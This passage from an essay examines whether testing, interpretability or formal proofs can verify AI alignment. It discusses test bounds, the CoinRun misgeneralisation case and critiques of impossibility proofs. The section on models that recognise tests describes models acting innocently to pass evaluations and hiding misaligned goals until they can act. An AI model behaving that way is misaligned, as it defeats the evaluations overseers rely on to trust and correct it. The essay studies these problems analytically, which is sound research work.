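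Training is not a random choice of files, and philosophers disagree about how far mathematics supports a preference for simplicity. One relevant result concerns a set of candidate rules that each take b bits to write down. There are at most 2^b of them, so the chance that any rule with a failure rate of ε or more passes n random tests is at most 2^b × (1 − ε)^n, which is below 5 percent if

n ≥ (0.69b + 3)/ε.

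Longer descriptions need more evidence, but the calculation works equally well for any set of 2^b rules chosen in advance, including very complicated ones. Daniel Herrmann has argued that learning theory therefore gives no reason to prefer simple hypotheses, since equally efficient "Anti-Occam" methods could favour the most complex ones. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that Herrmann left out key elements of the theory, and that these elements make such methods impossible.

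A developer can avoid this dispute by testing a finished network on new inputs. There is then only one candidate, so b is 0 and the formula becomes the 3/n bound again.

Simplicity doesn't guarantee alignment either, because the simplest rule that fits the training data may be the wrong one. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, cites an experiment with the video game CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agents learned to run to the end instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, "give answers that people will approve of" may fit a chatbot's training as well as "be honest" does. Neither rule is artificial in the way that "grue" is. Tests can expose wrong rules of this kind, unlike a rule tied to a future date, but only if they include cases where the right and wrong rules lead to different behavior, such as a CoinRun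 level with the coin moved.

### A model that can tell it is being tested

Arvan's answer to the comparison with gravity is that a language model, unlike a falling stone, can recognise when it is being tested and change its behaviour. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues in which models recognised tests and acted innocently to pass ones they would otherwise have failed. Arvan adds that the best strategy for a model with misaligned goals would be to hide them until it can act on them.

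This is a better argument than step 4. "Behave well during tests and pursue other goals the rest of the time" is a short rule, and training might produce it because training rewards models for doing well when observed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model follows this rule and never mistakes a test for real use. If the model passed a million tests, that chance would still be 10 percent, because an aligned model would have produced the same results.

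But the argument now depends on facts about particular models, such as how often they recognise tests and whether they have goals to hide. Most of what researchers know about these facts comes from tests. Arvan uses such findings as evidence of what language models do in general, which he couldn't do if finite observations never supported a general conclusion. And if a model recognises only some of its tests, the ones it doesn't recognise still provide evidence.

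*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* agrees with Arvan that studying a model's internals won't be a highly reliable way to find hidden goals, and takes the same view of testing its behaviour. But it recommends combining the two. For example, a developer could give a model apparent opportunities to misbehave, train it to be more forthcoming, or insert misleading beliefs to trick it. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) also rejects the claim that understanding these networks is hopeless, because relatively simple techniques have already found interpretable structure in large models. It argues that the open question is how much researchers can understand.

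None of this fully answers the point about power in step 3, because the 3/n bound doesn't cover situations that are too dangerous to test.

### Attempts at a formal proof of impossibility

Three preprints from 2025 and 2026 make related claims in mathematical form. The most sweeping, Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025), offers five proofs that perfect safety is impossible. Yao also describes a paradox in which developers use machine learning because nobody can list all the rules for good behaviour, but would need training examples covering all those rules to make a model safe. Yet digit classifiers label about 99 percent of new pictures correctly, although nobody listed the rules for recognising a 7. They still make some errors, so the paradox rules out perfection at most.

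One of the five proofs concludes that safe models have zero volume among all possible models. This is another counting argument, and it doesn't show that safe models are hard to find deliberately. Whole numbers have zero total length on the number line, but it is easy to pick one on purpose. Networks in real computers also have finitely many possible settings, so if even one setting is safe, the safe share is greater than zero.

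Yao says that the results still hold when some error is acceptable, but the paper uses "error" in two senses. In one, safety with a tolerance ε requires that no input leads to a catastrophe, and that no input within a distance ε of it does either. Because this must hold for every input, it is equivalent to perfect safety. In the other, error is the share of inputs on which the model acts unsafely, and random tests can put an upper limit on that share. Showing that it is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion tests with no unsafe action, which is a lot of testing but not logically impossible.

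Spelda and Stritecky make a narrower claim about predicting how many mistakes a model will make, token by token, compared with the safest possible answer to a harmful request. The best limit on mistakes that any method can guarantee is the Littlestone dimension of the set of safe answers. Under a common assumption in complexity theory, no method can even approximate this number in reasonable time for every such set. Spelda and Stritecky see an advantage in this, because attackers who can't see the safe answers can't calculate the number either. Developers can still measure how often a model answers such requests badly.

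Agarwal asks what a certificate of alignment would have to guarantee, and names three requirements:

- **Soundness:** the procedure never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Generality:** it covers every possible input and certifies every system that is aligned.
- **Tractability:** it finishes in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the system.

Agarwal argues that a procedure can meet any two of these requirements but never all three.

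| Requirement given up | What is still possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | A correct verdict for all inputs, after an impractically long time | Checking every linear region of a ReLU network |
| Generality | A proof for a limited set of inputs | The ACAS Xu properties |
| Soundness | A quick verdict that may be wrong | Scores based on human preferences, or a failure rate estimated from random tests |

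The paper gives three proofs, each showing that two of the requirements rule out the third. These conclusions are all logically equivalent to saying that the three requirements can't hold together, so one valid proof is enough. The most secure one relies on the NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues. For language models, Agarwal makes the stronger claim that no procedure could decide the question for all of them, even with unlimited time. That requires models with unlimited precision or unlimited room for reasoning. A model with a fixed context window has finitely many prompts, so a computer could in principle try them all. Even for unlimited models, the claim rules out a procedure that works on every model but not a proof about a particular one.

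The other two proofs have problems. One considers two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons, so they give the same output for every input. Agarwal argues that one might be aligned and the other misaligned, because alignment depends on internal structure. But this contradicts the theorem's assumption that alignment depends only on what a system computes. The CoinRun agents don't support the claim, because they match a well-behaved agent only on the training levels.

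The remaining proof assumes that a fast procedure can examine only a finite number of a network's outputs, so it can't distinguish two networks that differ only in the outputs it hasn't examined. But a procedure can also read the weights, as the verifiers for ACAS Xu do.

Ordinary safety engineering gives up generality first. An aircraft's certificate applies within stated operating limits, and regulators can refuse a design they can't analyse, even if it would have been safe. Within those limits, engineers usually also give up strict soundness by accepting a small probability of failure, based on how serious the consequences would be. Agarwal objects that using this approach for alignment requires a precise target, and nobody has a formula for alignment, so a claim that a system is "99% aligned" has no clear meaning. Developers can, however, set a precise target for a narrower property,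 such as how often an assistant gives working instructions for making a nerve agent.
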